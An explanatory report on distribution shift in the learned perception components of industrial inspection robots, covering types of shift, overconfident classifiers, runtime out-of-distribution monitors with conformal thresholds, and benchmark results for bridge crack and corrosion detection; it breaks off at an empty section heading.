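# Distribution shift in industrial inspection robots: degraded sensors, unfamiliar conditions and unseen corrosion

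## Inspection robots, distribution shift and how it is detected

Inspection robots carry cameras, ultrasonic probes and other instruments to find damage before it causes a leak or a shutdown. They work in places that people can reach only slowly, expensively or at some risk, such as the underside of a bridge, the inside of a pipeline or the hull of a ship. Engineers write some of the robots' software by hand, but other components learn from training data. A corrosion detector, for example, learns from photographs on which people have marked the rust. A learned component tends to work well on inputs that resemble its training data, but it can fail without any error message on inputs that do not. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It is common in inspection work because lenses get dirty, water becomes cloudy, and the defects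 that matter most are often the least photographed.

### The robots and their use in 2026

Drones inspect long or high structures. On 3 February 2026 a fixed-wing drone from Censys Technologies followed 77.7 miles of high-voltage line in Florida in under two and a half hours. It carried a camera and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) to find places where trees had grown too close to the wires. The crew spent 21 hours planning the flight, according to the maker's account in POWER's *77 Miles, One Drone*.

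Legged robots walk set routes through plants designed for people, including up and down stairs. ANYmal X, from the Swiss company ANYbotics, has thermal, visual, acoustic and gas sensors and checks pumps, compressors and valves for overheating, leaks and abnormal noise. MarineLink's *ANYbotics Delivers Explosion-Protected Inspection Robots for Offshore Energy* reported that customers began receiving it in autumn 2026.

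Crawlers stay in contact with the steel they examine. Komodo, a crawler from the American company Gecko Robotics, scans a ship's decks and plates with a sensor that uses electromagnetism to create ultrasonic waves in the metal. SlashGear's *The US Navy's Using Wall-Crawling Robots To Help With Tricky Ship Repairs* explains that this sensor works through paint and rust, so nobody has to scrape the surface first. Other tools inspect pipelines from the inside. The common magnetic type, described in Pipeline Technology Journal's *ROSEN Group Expands Pipeline Inspection Services with Advanced Data Analysis Upgrade*, magnetizes the pipe wall as it passes and records where something, such as missing metal, disturbs the field.

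Underwater vehicles are either remotely operated vehicles (ROVs), which a person steers through a tether, or autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), which carry out their missions alone. FlatFish, an AUV from the Italian contractor Saipem, inspected structures and pipelines and measured wall thickness in acceptance tests with the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, according to MarineLink's *Surveys, Offshore Energy Inspections Leverage Autonomous Technology*.

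It is hard to say how many of these machines are in use, because the figures come from companies that make, sell or operate them, and the companies count different things. Skydio (2026), an American drone maker, said it had shipped more than 60,000 drones in a release that also announced a factory investment. Over 450 of its roughly 3,800 customers are utilities and energy companies, but it also supplies police forces and military units, so the share of its drones used for inspection is unknown. AirData, which sells software for managing drone fleets, counts more than 120 energy and utility organizations on its platform (T&D World, *AirData Reports Growth in Utility and Energy Sector Drone Programs*).

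ANYbotics claims that its legged robots perform over 120,000 autonomous inspections a month for more than 50 customers. Customers have over 1,500 of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots, according to the company's product page, *Spot*. Two Spots at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries' plant in Singapore completed more than 90,000 inspections between April and November 2026, with a mission success rate of 99%, which is not the same as the share of gauges read correctly. International Business Times Australia's *Robot Dog Spot Logs 90,000 Inspections as Boston Dynamics Expands GlobalFoundries Deal* reports these figures from the two companies.

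The crawler figures are mostly contract values. Gecko Robotics (2026) announced a US Navy contract in March with a ceiling of $71 million and a first batch of 18 ships. By October the ceiling had risen to $300 million, though this is a maximum and not guaranteed spending, according to MarineLink's *Gecko Robotics' USN Contract Expands to $300m*. ROSEN, which builds and runs pipe tools, reports more than 150 inspection projects since 2023 with one upgraded method of analysing its magnetic data. The underwater ROV operator Oceaneering told investors in July 2026 that it had 250 ROV systems, in use 66% of the time. According to Oceaneering's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), 64% of those working days went to drilling support. The rest went to services from vessels, only some of which are inspection.

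So robotic inspection is ordinary commercial work by now. None of these figures bears on how often the learned components are wrong.

### Which parts are learned

The most obvious learned task is finding defects. A model either draws a box around each suspected crack in an image or labels every pixel as corroded or sound, which is called segmentation. Buzz Solutions, which sells such software to electric utilities, says its customers spent 2025 moving from tagging images by hand to full analysis by AI. Models also read instruments. In April 2026 Boston Dynamics put Google's Gemini Robotics model into its Spot robot to read industrial gauges, according to Automation World's *Boston Dynamics and Google Bring Gemini AI to Spot Robot*.

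Robots also use learned components to locate themselves and move. Satellite signals don't reach the inside of a tank, so a drone there has to estimate its position from its own sensors. Skydio (2026) markets its R10 drone for such spaces and says AI steers it around obstacles, even in complete darkness. Walking and swimming controllers are often trained with reinforcement learning, in which a control policy improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward and usually in a simulator. A research kit for Spot trains new gaits this way, according to Boston Dynamics' *Partnership will focus on using reinforcement learning* (2025).

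A wrong steering command moves the robot immediately, whereas a wrong defect label is stored in a database, where a person may still catch it.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for an input, such as a photograph of a steel plate, and y for its correct label, such as "corroded" or "sound". The training data are a sample from a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each pairing of image and label. In use, the robot's images and their correct labels come from a second joint distribution. Distribution shift means that the two differ. A joint distribution factors in two ways,

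p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y),

and the factors show where the difference can lie. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York, separate three cases on this basis.

In a covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. For example, a film of silt on an underwater camera reduces the contrast of its pictures, but an inspector would still label every plate as before. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, worn sensor mountings and weather beyond what the designers expected among the causes. If the silt becomes thick enough to hide the rust, the image no longer determines the label, so p(y | x) has changed as well. The lens then has to be cleaned, because retraining will not help.

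In a label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. Engineers who build a training set usually look for damage, so perhaps half of their photographs show corrosion. On a well-kept hull the share may be 1 in 100. Corroded steel looks the same in both settings, but the classifier's probabilities are badly off on the hull. Suppose a corroded plate is four times as likely as a sound one to produce a given image. If half of all plates are corroded, the chance that the plate in the image is corroded is 80%. If 1 in 100 is corroded, the odds are 4 × 1/99, and the chance is about 4%. The extreme case is a type of corrosion missing from the training set, which has a training probability of zero, and the review also counts new classes as label shift.

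In a concept shift, p(x) stays the same and p(y | x) changes. For example, a pipeline operator might tighten its standard so that light surface rust that passed last year now counts as a defect. Software that examines only the images cannot detect this change because the images are the same as before.

In practice, a change of site tends to combine all of these. A bridge in another country may have differently coloured concrete and more cracks, and its owner may rate cracks on a different scale.

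A steering policy has no labels, so the scheme needs adapting. Drawing on reinforcement learning research, Hodge and colleagues distinguish a change in sensor readings from a change in the effects of the robot's actions. Nightfall is an example of the first. Their example of the second is a change in tyre friction. For an underwater vehicle, the equivalent would be a strong current, or a new payload that slows its response to its thrusters.

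Distribution shift is a property of whole datasets. A single image is called out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the training data by some stated measure. One such measure uses a neural network to reduce each image to a few hundred numbers, then calculates the distance to the nearest training image. Two measures can disagree about the same image. An OOD image can also fall within the operational design domain, the written list of conditions under which the system is meant to work. For example, the list may include murky water even though nobody collected training images of it.

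### Why a classifier can be confident and wrong

One might hope that a classifier would report low confidence on strange inputs. Often it does not, and the reason lies in how it computes confidence. The network gives each class i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

These probabilities always add up to 1, so a classifier with the two classes "corroded" and "sound" must divide the full probability between them, even for a photograph of a starfish. *Trimming the Risk* (Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024), a study of visual inspection in factories, also notes that a network produces an output for any input in the right numerical form, however meaningless that input is for its task.

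A classifier can give a confident answer for an unfamiliar object such as a starfish, rather than a 50–50 result that would at least be a warning, because training settles the boundary between the classes only where there are training examples. Elsewhere the network still applies the same formula. In the last layer of a typical network, each score is a weighted sum of features, so stronger features push the scores further apart. A gap of 4 between the two scores gives a probability of 98.2%. If the same features are twice as strong, the gap is 8 (leaving aside any constant term) and the probability is 99.97%. If the network relies on orange colour and rough texture as signs of rust, an orange sponge on a pier leg may have more of both than any rust in the training set. The classifier would then call the sponge corrosion with more confidence than it gives to real corrosion.

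A standard remedy is calibration, which adjusts the confidence so that about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right. Abbassi and colleagues use a simple version called temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant T before the softmax. They choose T using validation images, which resemble the training images. With T = 2, the sponge's gap shrinks from 8 to 4, but its probability is still 98.2%. Abbassi and colleagues warn that calibrated confidence can fail when the data drift. Their system retrains on labels that it generates itself, so a confident mistake would feed back into the model. They therefore use a second filter, which compares each new image with the training images and doesn't rely on the classifier's prediction. In tests on printed popsicle sticks and glass bottles, less than 9% of the wrongly labelled images got past both filters.

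Other methods, Bayesian ones among them, try to produce a better uncertainty figure from the model itself.

### Measuring the detector

Work on defect detection often reports precision and recall. Precision is the share of the detector's findings that are real defects, and recall is the share of real defects that the detector finds. If a structure has 100 corroded panels and the detector flags 90 panels, of which 72 are corroded, precision is 72/90 = 80% and recall is 72/100 = 72%. Changing the minimum score at which the detector reports a defect usually raises one measure and lowers the other.

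Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted region matches the true one. It is the area the two share, divided by the total area they cover together. If a predicted patch of rust and the true patch are 100 pixels each and overlap in 80, the IoU is 80/120, or 67%. This is a strict score, since the prediction found 80% of the rust and 80% of its pixels were correct. For detectors that draw boxes, testers often count a box as correct when its IoU with the true box is at least 50%, so published precision or recall can depend on the threshold they choose.

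All of these require correct labels. New surveys don't come with labels as test sets do, so a learned component can get much worse in service without anybody noticing.

### Runtime monitors and their errors

A runtime monitor is software that checks a learned component in use and raises an alarm when the component's output should not be trusted. It usually scores how unusual each input is and compares the score with a threshold. Hodge and colleagues distinguish monitors that use the component's own internal features from separate models wrapped around it. The first kind needs less computing, but its performance depends on that of the component it checks.

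A monitor can raise a false alarm when the component is working, or miss an alarm when the component is failing. Whether an image is OOD is a separate question from whether it causes a failure, since a detector may work correctly on an unusual photograph and then miss a crack in a familiar one. Assuming for now that the component fails on every OOD image and on no others makes the arithmetic easier.

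The York review recommends that engineers specify a monitor by its false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. For example, suppose a monitor catches 95% of out-of-distribution (OOD) images with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 1% of images are OOD. In 10,000 images, it would on average catch 95 of the 100 OOD images and raise 495 false alarms on the other 9,900.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
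| OOD images | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ordinary images | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All images | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, about 16%. Ordinary images outnumber OOD images by 99 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. If 20% of the images were OOD, 83% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. The absence of an alarm is much more reliable here, because only 5 of the 9,410 images without one are OOD.

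A rate of 16% is probably tolerable if an alarm sends a photograph to a person for a ten-second look, but not if it makes an AUV abandon a dive. Volume matters too. At the 120,000 inspections a month that ANYbotics reports, a monitor like this one would produce nearly 6,000 false alarms a month if it made a single decision per inspection.

### Setting the threshold

Choosing a threshold by eye leaves the false-alarm rate unknown. Conformal prediction offers a way to set it from data. Engineers collect a calibration set of n inputs on which the component worked and which played no part in training. They compute the monitor's score for each and sort the scores from smallest to largest. For a tolerated false-alarm rate a, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, with

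k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 45 and a = 0.1 the product is 46 × 0.9 = 41.4, so k = 42. The monitor raises an alarm whenever a new score exceeds the 42nd smallest of the 45.

The proof ranks the score of one new, ordinary input together with the 45 calibration scores. If all 46 come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 46 (ties aside). It exceeds the 42nd calibration score only if its rank is 43, 44, 45 or 46, which has a probability of 4/46, or 8.7%. Without the "+1", the threshold would be the 41st score, because 90% of 45 is 40.5, which rounds up to 41. The probability would then be 5/46, or 10.9%, which is over the limit. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, omits the "+1" and therefore treats its error level as approximate.

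A stricter limit needs more calibration data. With 45 scores and a = 0.01, the formula gives k = 46. There is no 46th score, so the monitor could never raise an alarm. A 1% limit needs at least 99 calibration inputs.

The 8.7% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. If the data are independent, the true rate for a particular set of 45 varies around that average with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so it could be well above 10%.

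The method requires the new input to come "from the same source" as the calibration inputs. Technically, they must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would leave their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but robot data often do not, as *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) acknowledges after using the method on a two-armed robot. Successive measurements resemble each other, so 45 consecutive video frames from one dive are closer to one independent example than to 45. Hardware wear or sensor drift also shifts the distribution after calibration.

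A false alarm becomes more likely as a run gets longer. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a run of 100 frames would have a 99.4% chance of at least one. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a rather conservative solution, which is to use the highest score in each successful run as one calibration score, so that n is the number of runs, not frames. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives a run-level guarantee of this kind, which limits the probability of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run.

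The method does not limit the share of OOD inputs that go unnoticed. A monitor that assigned random scores would still satisfy the guarantee. With n = 45 and a = 0.1, it would raise false alarms 8.7% of the time and catch only 8.7% of the OOD images. Detection depends on whether OOD inputs score higher than normal ones, which only tests on OOD inputs can show.

The false-alarm guarantee no longer holds when the data shift. With a new camera, every image may score above the old threshold even though the defect detector still works. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges this problem for robots that take on new tasks. Its guarantee requires calibration runs and later runs to be exchangeable, but engineers have no runs of an unseen task when they calibrate.

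The procedure can instead be calibrated on failures. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) does this for a robot that handles an open bottle. The calibration scores come from actions that caused a spill, and the resulting threshold limits the probability of accepting such an action. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) likewise controls the miss rate of a camera alarm. This approach requires recorded failures that resemble future ones. An operator could collect them for fouling by photographing test panels through dirty lenses, but not for a form of corrosion that nobody has recorded.

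## Bridge damage in drone images: a new camera and viewpoint

A bridge authority that starts flying drones usually has decades of inspectors' photographs on which to train a damage detector. These photographs show defects that an inspector walked up to, whereas a drone records everything it passes. Testing the detector on more photographs from the same archive can't measure how much this difference matters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning for Crack Detection*, note that researchers have traditionally trained and tested crack detectors on single datasets, which limits the detectors' use elsewhere.

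Bartczak, Bassier and Vergauwen at KU Leuven in Belgium tested this change of camera and viewpoint in their 2026 paper, *Dataset review of exposed reinforcement in concrete bridges*. Exposed reinforcement is steel bars left visible where the concrete over them has broken away. Bare steel can corrode faster, and the bridge loses strength as the bars get thinner.

### From inspectors' photographs to drone images

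The Flemish transport department supplied 12,624 photographs taken with many cameras over decades of inspections. After several rounds of checking, the group kept 3,553 of them, with 8,808 boxes around exposed bars. Its drone test set, UBID-ER-val, has 250 images from flights at 18 concrete canal bridges in 2025. The drone followed planned routes under the decks while a pilot, who didn't know where the damage was, aimed the camera and tried to cover the whole bridge. The camera could tilt upwards by only 35 degrees, so it often photographed surfaces at an angle. Spider webs, stains and old repairs clutter the images, many of which are overexposed.

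The group also tested its detectors on images of exposed bars from three public datasets. CODEBRIM mostly shows large damage in the foreground. S2DS consists of close-up patches of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The third, dacl10k, has 9,920 images in all, taken from real bridge inspections (Flotzinger, 2024, *dacl10k Benchmark for Semantic Bridge Damage Segmentation*).

Four measures describe how the damage appears in each dataset. Size is the shorter side of the box in pixels, and area is the share of the image that the box covers. Centrality is higher when the box lies near the middle of the image or overlaps the central region. Sharpness measures the strength of the edges on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the averages:

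| Dataset | Size (pixels) | Area | Centrality | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 196 | 1.16% | 0.337 | 18.5 |
| Drone images | 89 | 0.13% | 0.233 | 26.9 |
| dacl10k | 247 | 4.18% | 0.456 | 25.9 |
| CODEBRIM | 299 | 2.81% | 0.258 | 6.9 |
| S2DS | 71 | 2.15% | 0.277 | 30.6 |

The clearest difference is that damage fills about a ninth as much of the picture in the drone images as in the training photographs. The drone images' measured centrality and sharpness were comparable with those of the other datasets, although Bartczak and colleagues had the impression that the drone images stood out in both. The drone images are even sharper on average than the training photographs, so blur is probably not the main problem.

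### The F2 score

The detectors were small versions of YOLOv8, a widely used model that draws boxes around objects. The group scored them with a combination of precision P and recall R:

Fβ = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally. The group mainly used F2 (β = 2), which gives more weight to recall. This suits inspection because a person can dismiss a false box but won't see a bar the detector missed.

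The best result on the drone images had a precision of 0.536 and a recall of 0.498, so

F2 = 5 × 0.536 × 0.498 / (4 × 0.536 + 0.498) = 1.335 / 2.642 = 0.505.

The detector found about half of the marked areas, and nearly half of its boxes were wrong. The precision and recall above give an F1 of 0.516 on the drone images, compared with a best F1 of 0.722 on held-out photographs from the Flemish archive.

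Even the F2 of 0.505 is somewhat inflated, because the group tried many settings and reported the one that scored best on the drone images. An operator surveying a new bridge could not choose settings this way, because they would have no labels to score against. The most important setting was the size to which the software shrinks each image before the detector processes it. The drone images are 5,280 pixels wide. At a width of 640 pixels, the shorter side of an average box is only 11 pixels, and the finest grid in YOLOv8 has one cell for every 8 pixels. At 4,000 pixels, which worked best, that side is 67 pixels. For dacl10k, the best size was 640. When the group kept the size used in training, the best F2 on the drone images was 0.129 lower, at about 0.376.

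### Cutting the image into tiles

Another way to preserve small details is to cut the image into overlapping tiles and run the detector on each one at full resolution. With tiles of 1,216 pixels and a 20% overlap, a drone image becomes 24 tiles. On the drone set, recall was 0.166 higher in the best tiled run than in the best run on whole images, but precision was 0.309 lower.

For every 100 marked areas, the detector finds about 50 and draws 43 false boxes when it runs on whole images. With tiles, it finds about 66 and draws about 226 false boxes. F2 falls slightly, to 0.480, even though it weights recall more heavily than precision.

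Recall rises because small bars keep all their pixels. Precision probably falls for two reasons, which the study did not separate. First, stains, joints and webs also keep their pixels, and most tiles contain only sound concrete, so the detector has many more chances to make a mistake. Second, a tile cuts away surroundings that might have shown that a dark line was a joint running the length of the girder. The detectors were trained on whole photographs, which inspectors had usually framed to include some damage.

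How much the false boxes matter depends on who has to deal with them. In an earlier trial, the same group flew a drone under a three-span bridge near Ghent. Bartczak, Bassier and Vergauwen (2025) report the trial in *Evaluation of a UAS-based Bridge Inspection Framework* (a UAS is a drone system). They set a low confidence threshold so that the detector would miss less damage, and it drew 16,822 boxes on 1,282 images. Software projected the boxes onto a 3D model of the bridge, discarded those that landed on the road, the ground or nothing, and merged boxes within 0.3 metres of each other. That left 1,813 candidates. A reviewer checked them in about four hours, or eight seconds each, and kept 66, of which 24 were exposed bars. Concrete joints, dirt and spider webs were common causes of false boxes.

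The missed damage is more worrying than the four hours, which is a reasonable time for a bridge inspection. On 18 labelled drone images from the trial, recall was only 0.422 even after the group had adjusted the settings on those same images, and tiling lowered it to 0.375. The group had not yet compared its list of 66 with a conventional inspection report, so nobody knows how much damage the system missed on the whole bridge.

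### The drone images were not the hardest

One would expect the drone images to produce the worst score in the 2026 study. They came second of four:

| Test set | Precision | Recall | Best F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dacl10k | 0.549 | 0.593 | 0.584 |
| Drone images | 0.536 | 0.498 | 0.505 |
| CODEBRIM | 0.418 | 0.434 | 0.430 |
| S2DS | 0.133 | 0.280 | 0.229 |

CODEBRIM has the largest damage in pixels, mostly against plain backgrounds, but the detectors did worse on it than on the drone images. This may be partly because its average sharpness is by far the lowest in the study. The way the damage is labelled may be another reason. In CODEBRIM, one box sometimes covers a whole group of bars, sometimes each bar has its own, and some images have both. In S2DS, the boxes fit tightly around the bars and leave out the broken concrete beside them, while the training labels sometimes include it.

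This can turn a useful detection into two errors. Suppose a bare bar is 300 pixels long and 30 wide, and the detector draws a box of 300 by 90 pixels around the whole damaged patch. The IoU is 30/90, or 33%. Bartczak and colleagues required at least 50%, so this detection would count as a missed bar and a false box, although an inspector would be satisfied with it. They saw many such cases where several bars lay close together. This is concept shift, because the same picture has a different correct answer in another dataset. They labelled both the training photographs and the drone images themselves, which may have raised the drone score, but they did not test this.

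Field conditions can differ from the training photographs in several ways. The drone images differ mainly in scale and clutter, and S2DS differs in scale and labelling. A detector could therefore improve on one dataset and get worse on another. For example, removing small damage from the training set raised F2 on dacl10k by 0.133 under otherwise identical settings, but the best score on the drone images fell by 0.076. Training only on views from under the deck, the kind the drone takes, lowered the drone score by 0.146. But that subset had only 207 photographs, so the loss of data may have outweighed the benefit of matching the drone's viewpoint.

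The study did not include a runtime monitor. Checking data coverage could have revealed the difference in scale before the first flight, since the lens and the distance to the concrete determine how many pixels a bar occupies. An operational design domain could set a minimum number of pixels per bar. It would also need a rule for what counts as one area of damage. The sharpness measure distinguishes CODEBRIM from the training photographs, but none of the four measures shows whether a box covers one bar or a whole group.

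### Cracks in the Foundation

The Leuven detectors were never trained on drone images. A much larger dataset from IBM Research and ETH Zurich, released in May 2026, gives an idea of how much such training helps. For *Cracks in the Foundation*, Farronato, Avogaro and colleagues (2026) collected 12,896 images over five years with infrastructure owners in Denmark, Sweden and Switzerland. Most come from drones, and most show concrete bridges. The images average 16.7 megapixels, and the dataset also includes a version split into 148,642 tiles.

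Annotators outlined 103,827 defects in six classes: algae, cracks, net-cracks (connected cracks that form a mesh), cracks with mineral deposits, rust, and spalling (where concrete has broken away). Cracks make up 59% of them.

The team split the images into training (70%), validation (15%) and test (15%) sets, keeping each inspection batch together. This keeps all images of the same spot in one set, though other parts of the same bridge can appear in another. The IBM and ETH test therefore uses new patches of concrete, but the owners, cameras and types of structure change little. A stricter method is to keep all images of a bridge in the same set. *Contour-Native Bridge Defect Detection and Compact Digital Archiving with Frequency-Supervised Fourier Contours* (2026) took the source bridge into account when dividing 3,767 drone images, so that repeated views would not inflate the scores.

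Its scores are in mean average precision (mAP). To calculate average precision for one class, testers rank the detections by confidence and note the precision each time the list reaches a real defect. Suppose there are four cracks and the detector returns five boxes, ranked by confidence, that are right, wrong, right, right and wrong. Precision is 1/1 at the first crack, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The detector misses the fourth crack, which counts as 0. The average precision is (1 + 0.667 + 0.75 + 0)/4 = 0.60. Standard software also applies a smoothing step, which this example leaves out. The mean over all classes is the mAP. Farronato and colleagues also average over ten IoU thresholds from 50% to 95%, so a high score requires very accurate outlines. They multiply the result by 100.

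### General-purpose models without training on defects

The team first tried foundation models, which have learned from huge general collections of images, without training them on the dataset. This is called zero-shot testing. SAM3 is a model that outlines whatever a short phrase names, and Qwen3-VL is a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. SAM3-Agent combines the two. The table compares them with the best models that the team trained on the dataset, all using tiles:

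| Model | Information about the defects | Output | mAP | Cracks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, largest version | class names | boxes | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| SAM3 | class names | outlines | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| SAM3-Agent | written request | outlines | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| SAM3 | correct box around each defect | outlines | 34.2 | 1.9 |
| RF-DETR, small version | training on the dataset | boxes | 36.2 | 38.3 |
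| EoMT with DINOv3 | training on the dataset | outlines | 24.2 | 4.7 |

The smaller versions of Qwen3-VL scored between 1.5 and 2.0. SAM3 did much better when given the correct box around each defect, but it still could not trace cracks.

Scores this close to zero can come from a fault in the test. In *SAM3-LoRA*, Malaisree, Youwai and colleagues (2026) at first measured an overlap of about 0.02 for a model whose outlines looked accurate, because their software was comparing each prediction with the wrong image. The corrected figure was about 0.86. A similar fault seems unlikely for the IBM and ETH dataset, because several models failed in a similar way and only 0.3% of Qwen3-VL's answers had formatting errors. With the corrected software, Malaisree and colleagues also found that SAM3 without extra training reached a pixel IoU of 0.017 on both S2DS and a set of tunnel images. On S2DS it marked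 99% of the crack pixels, but also so much of the surrounding concrete that the IoU for cracks was 0.15, and it found none of the spalling. *CoRe-SAM3* (2026) likewise reports that SAM3 responds to the word "crack" but misses faint cracks and marks background that resembles them.

General-purpose models do better on some other tests, mostly because the tasks are less demanding. *Can Large Multimodal Models Inspect Buildings?* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 487 images of building facades. Gemini 3 Pro named 93% of the types of damage present, but its F1 for drawing boxes around the damage was 0.42, the highest of any model tested. An image-editing version of Gemini produced outlines with a mean IoU of 0.74. This does not contradict the SAM3 results, because the scoring covered only regions fixed in advance, so the model did not have to find the damage.

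*CivilBench* (Yuan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score about 25%. On questions about visible damage and materials, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 60.5% and GPT-5 scored 55.6%. Both scored about 88% on a group of questions that included hazards, causes and repairs. These two models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

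A little training on defects makes SAM3 much more accurate. Malaisree and colleagues raised its pixel IoU on S2DS from 0.017 to 0.855 by adjusting less than 1% of its parameters using 563 training images. On the tunnel images, it rose to 0.338. They trained and tested within each dataset, so these gains may not carry over to an unfamiliar structure. They also found that if every training prompt names a defect that is present, the model learns to respond to any prompt, and asking for a "car" returns the crack. None of their ten accuracy measures could reveal this, because all of them used prompts for defects in the image. Adding prompts for absent objects during training reduced the problem.

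### A plateau with little shift

Farronato and colleagues trained 17 models on their dataset. The best scores were 24.2 for outlines and 36.2 for boxes. These date from the dataset's release, and no newer ones seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Distribution shift can't be the main cause of the plateau near 25%, because the training and test images share owners, cameras and often bridges. dacl10k had a similar ceiling when it came out, with Flotzinger reporting a mean IoU of 0.42 for the best model, which had trained on images from the same collection.

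The shape of cracks explains some of the difficulty. RF-DETR, the best model for boxes, scored 38.3 for boxes around cracks but only 1.3 for their outlines, so it often located a crack that it could not trace. If a straight crack is 4 pixels wide and the predicted outline is 2 pixels too far to one side, the two share 2 pixels out of 6, and the resulting IoU of 33% fails at every threshold. Malaisree and colleagues also point out that if a model outlines one crack as two separate halves, each half has an IoU of at most about 50%, and the test can record one miss and two false detections. Their trained model had an mAP below 0.10 on S2DS, on a scale from 0 to 1, despite its pixel IoU of 0.855. Strict scoring is only part of the explanation, because their pixel IoU for cracks alone was still only about 0.43.

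Cracks are also hard for people to label. When several non-experts marked the same images for Farronato and colleagues, they often disagreed about whether there was a defect. The team later rejected 8 of 15 batches from a professional labelling company at first review. The team estimates that after corrections, about 3% of the labels are false and 4% of the defects are unlabelled, too few errors to explain the plateau.

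Scale matters here too. A medium-sized YOLO model had a box score of 16.1 on whole images shrunk to fit into memory, and 32.8 on tiles. The comparison is not exact, because the tiled version leaves out the smallest defects. Still, tiles worked much better here than in the Leuven study, probably because these models were trained on tiles as well as tested on them.

The scores may be too optimistic for a real survey, since the team left out photographs that contained no defects. Most photographs of a sound bridge would show no defects, and each could trigger a false alarm. Farronato and colleagues don't know whether the plateau comes from the design of the models or whether a dataset hundreds of times larger would remove it. Their dataset also has few steel bridges and none from outside Europe, so they can't measure how much further the scores would fall on such bridges.

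## Corrosion missing from the training data: uncertainty and anomaly detection

Corrosion has no typical shape, whereas most cracks, though hard to outline, are thin lines. Vision researchers distinguish "things", such as cats and valves, which have typical outlines, from "stuff", such as sky and carpet, which doesn't. Nash, Zheng and Birbilis classify corrosion as stuff in *Deep learning corrosion detection with confidence* (npj Materials Degradation, 2022). At the time, the leading model on a public test of both categories had an F1 score of 0.746 for things and 0.488 for stuff.

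Colour is not a reliable guide either. Rust on steel is usually dull red, but it can be black, bright orange or green, and brick and some soils share its reds and browns. Nash, Drummond and Birbilis (2018), in *Quantity beats quality for semantic segmentation of corrosion in images*, list shadows, boulders, bricks and safety vests among the causes of false detections. They add that image compression and limited depth of focus often leave the edge of a corroded area undefined in a photograph. Rusty water running from a corroded bolt also stains the sound steel below it. Pimentel de Figueiredo, Eriksen and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete System for Automated 3D Semantic-Geometric Mapping of Corrosion*, mention this run-off as a complication for their detector, which reached a precision of about 70%.

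Many patches are also tiny. Half of the rust patches that Farronato and colleagues outlined cover less than about 2,300 pixels, the area of a square 48 pixels wide.

### What a camera can see

Some corrosion leaves no visible trace. A guide to bridge coatings from National Academies Press lists the signs that an inspector can look for, including pinpoint rust, rust blisters, rust creeping under the edge of the paint, severe pitting and pack rust, which builds up in layers. Each sign shows only part of the damage:

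| Form | What a photograph can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| General surface rust | colour and extent | how much metal is left |
| Pitting (small, deep holes) | open pits, from close enough | depth, and pits under rust or dirt |
| Corrosion under a coating | blisters, or rust where the coating has broken | metal loss under an intact coating |
| Pack rust | layers of rust pushing out of a joint | metal loss inside the joint |
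| Corrosion on the far side of a wall | nothing | all of it |

The standard ISO 8501-1 grades uncoated steel from A, which has little if any rust, to D, which has general pitting visible to the naked eye. *Pixel-level Corrosion Detection on Metal Constructions* (2020) used these grades to classify its 116 images. A model could learn to recognise grade D from photographs, but the danger to a pipe depends on how deep the pits are.

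More photographs will not help detect corrosion behind intact paint. Pimentel de Figueiredo and colleagues name eddy-current testing, which induces electric currents in the metal, as a way to find corrosion under protective coatings, and ultrasound as a way to find internal defects. Magnetic tools can also find missing metal in a pipe wall. The methods below apply only to corrosion that changes the image.

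### Few photographs and missing types

Public corrosion data are scarce, especially labelled data. A Brazilian dataset, *Images and pixel annotations for corrosion segmentation* (2023), has 1,024 field images, but only 35 are annotated. Each of those has five marked patches of corrosion, 5 by 5 pixels each, so the whole dataset has 4,375 pixels labelled as corroded.

Researchers often merge types or grades of corrosion to get enough examples of each class. *Attention-Enhanced Co-Interactive Fusion Network (AECIF-Net) for Automated Structural Condition Assessment* (2023) reduced four corrosion classes on steel bridges to two, corroded or not. *Binary Classification of Marine Corrosion Using Deep Learning* merged eight types in a set of 9,000 images, and its best model scored 100% on every measure. The test images came from the same collection, so an operator can't infer from the result how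 the model would handle a ninth type.

*Corrosion Image Data Set for Automating Scientific Assessment of Materials* (Yin, Josselyn and colleagues, 2021) presents 600 photographs of coated metal panels from ten years of laboratory tests. Scientists rate such panels from 0 (worst) to 10 (no corrosion), but the dataset includes only ratings from 5 to 9, so a model trained on it would have no examples of severe corrosion to learn from. Panels rated below 5 have failed the test, and the laboratory often throws them away.

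### Labels that disagree

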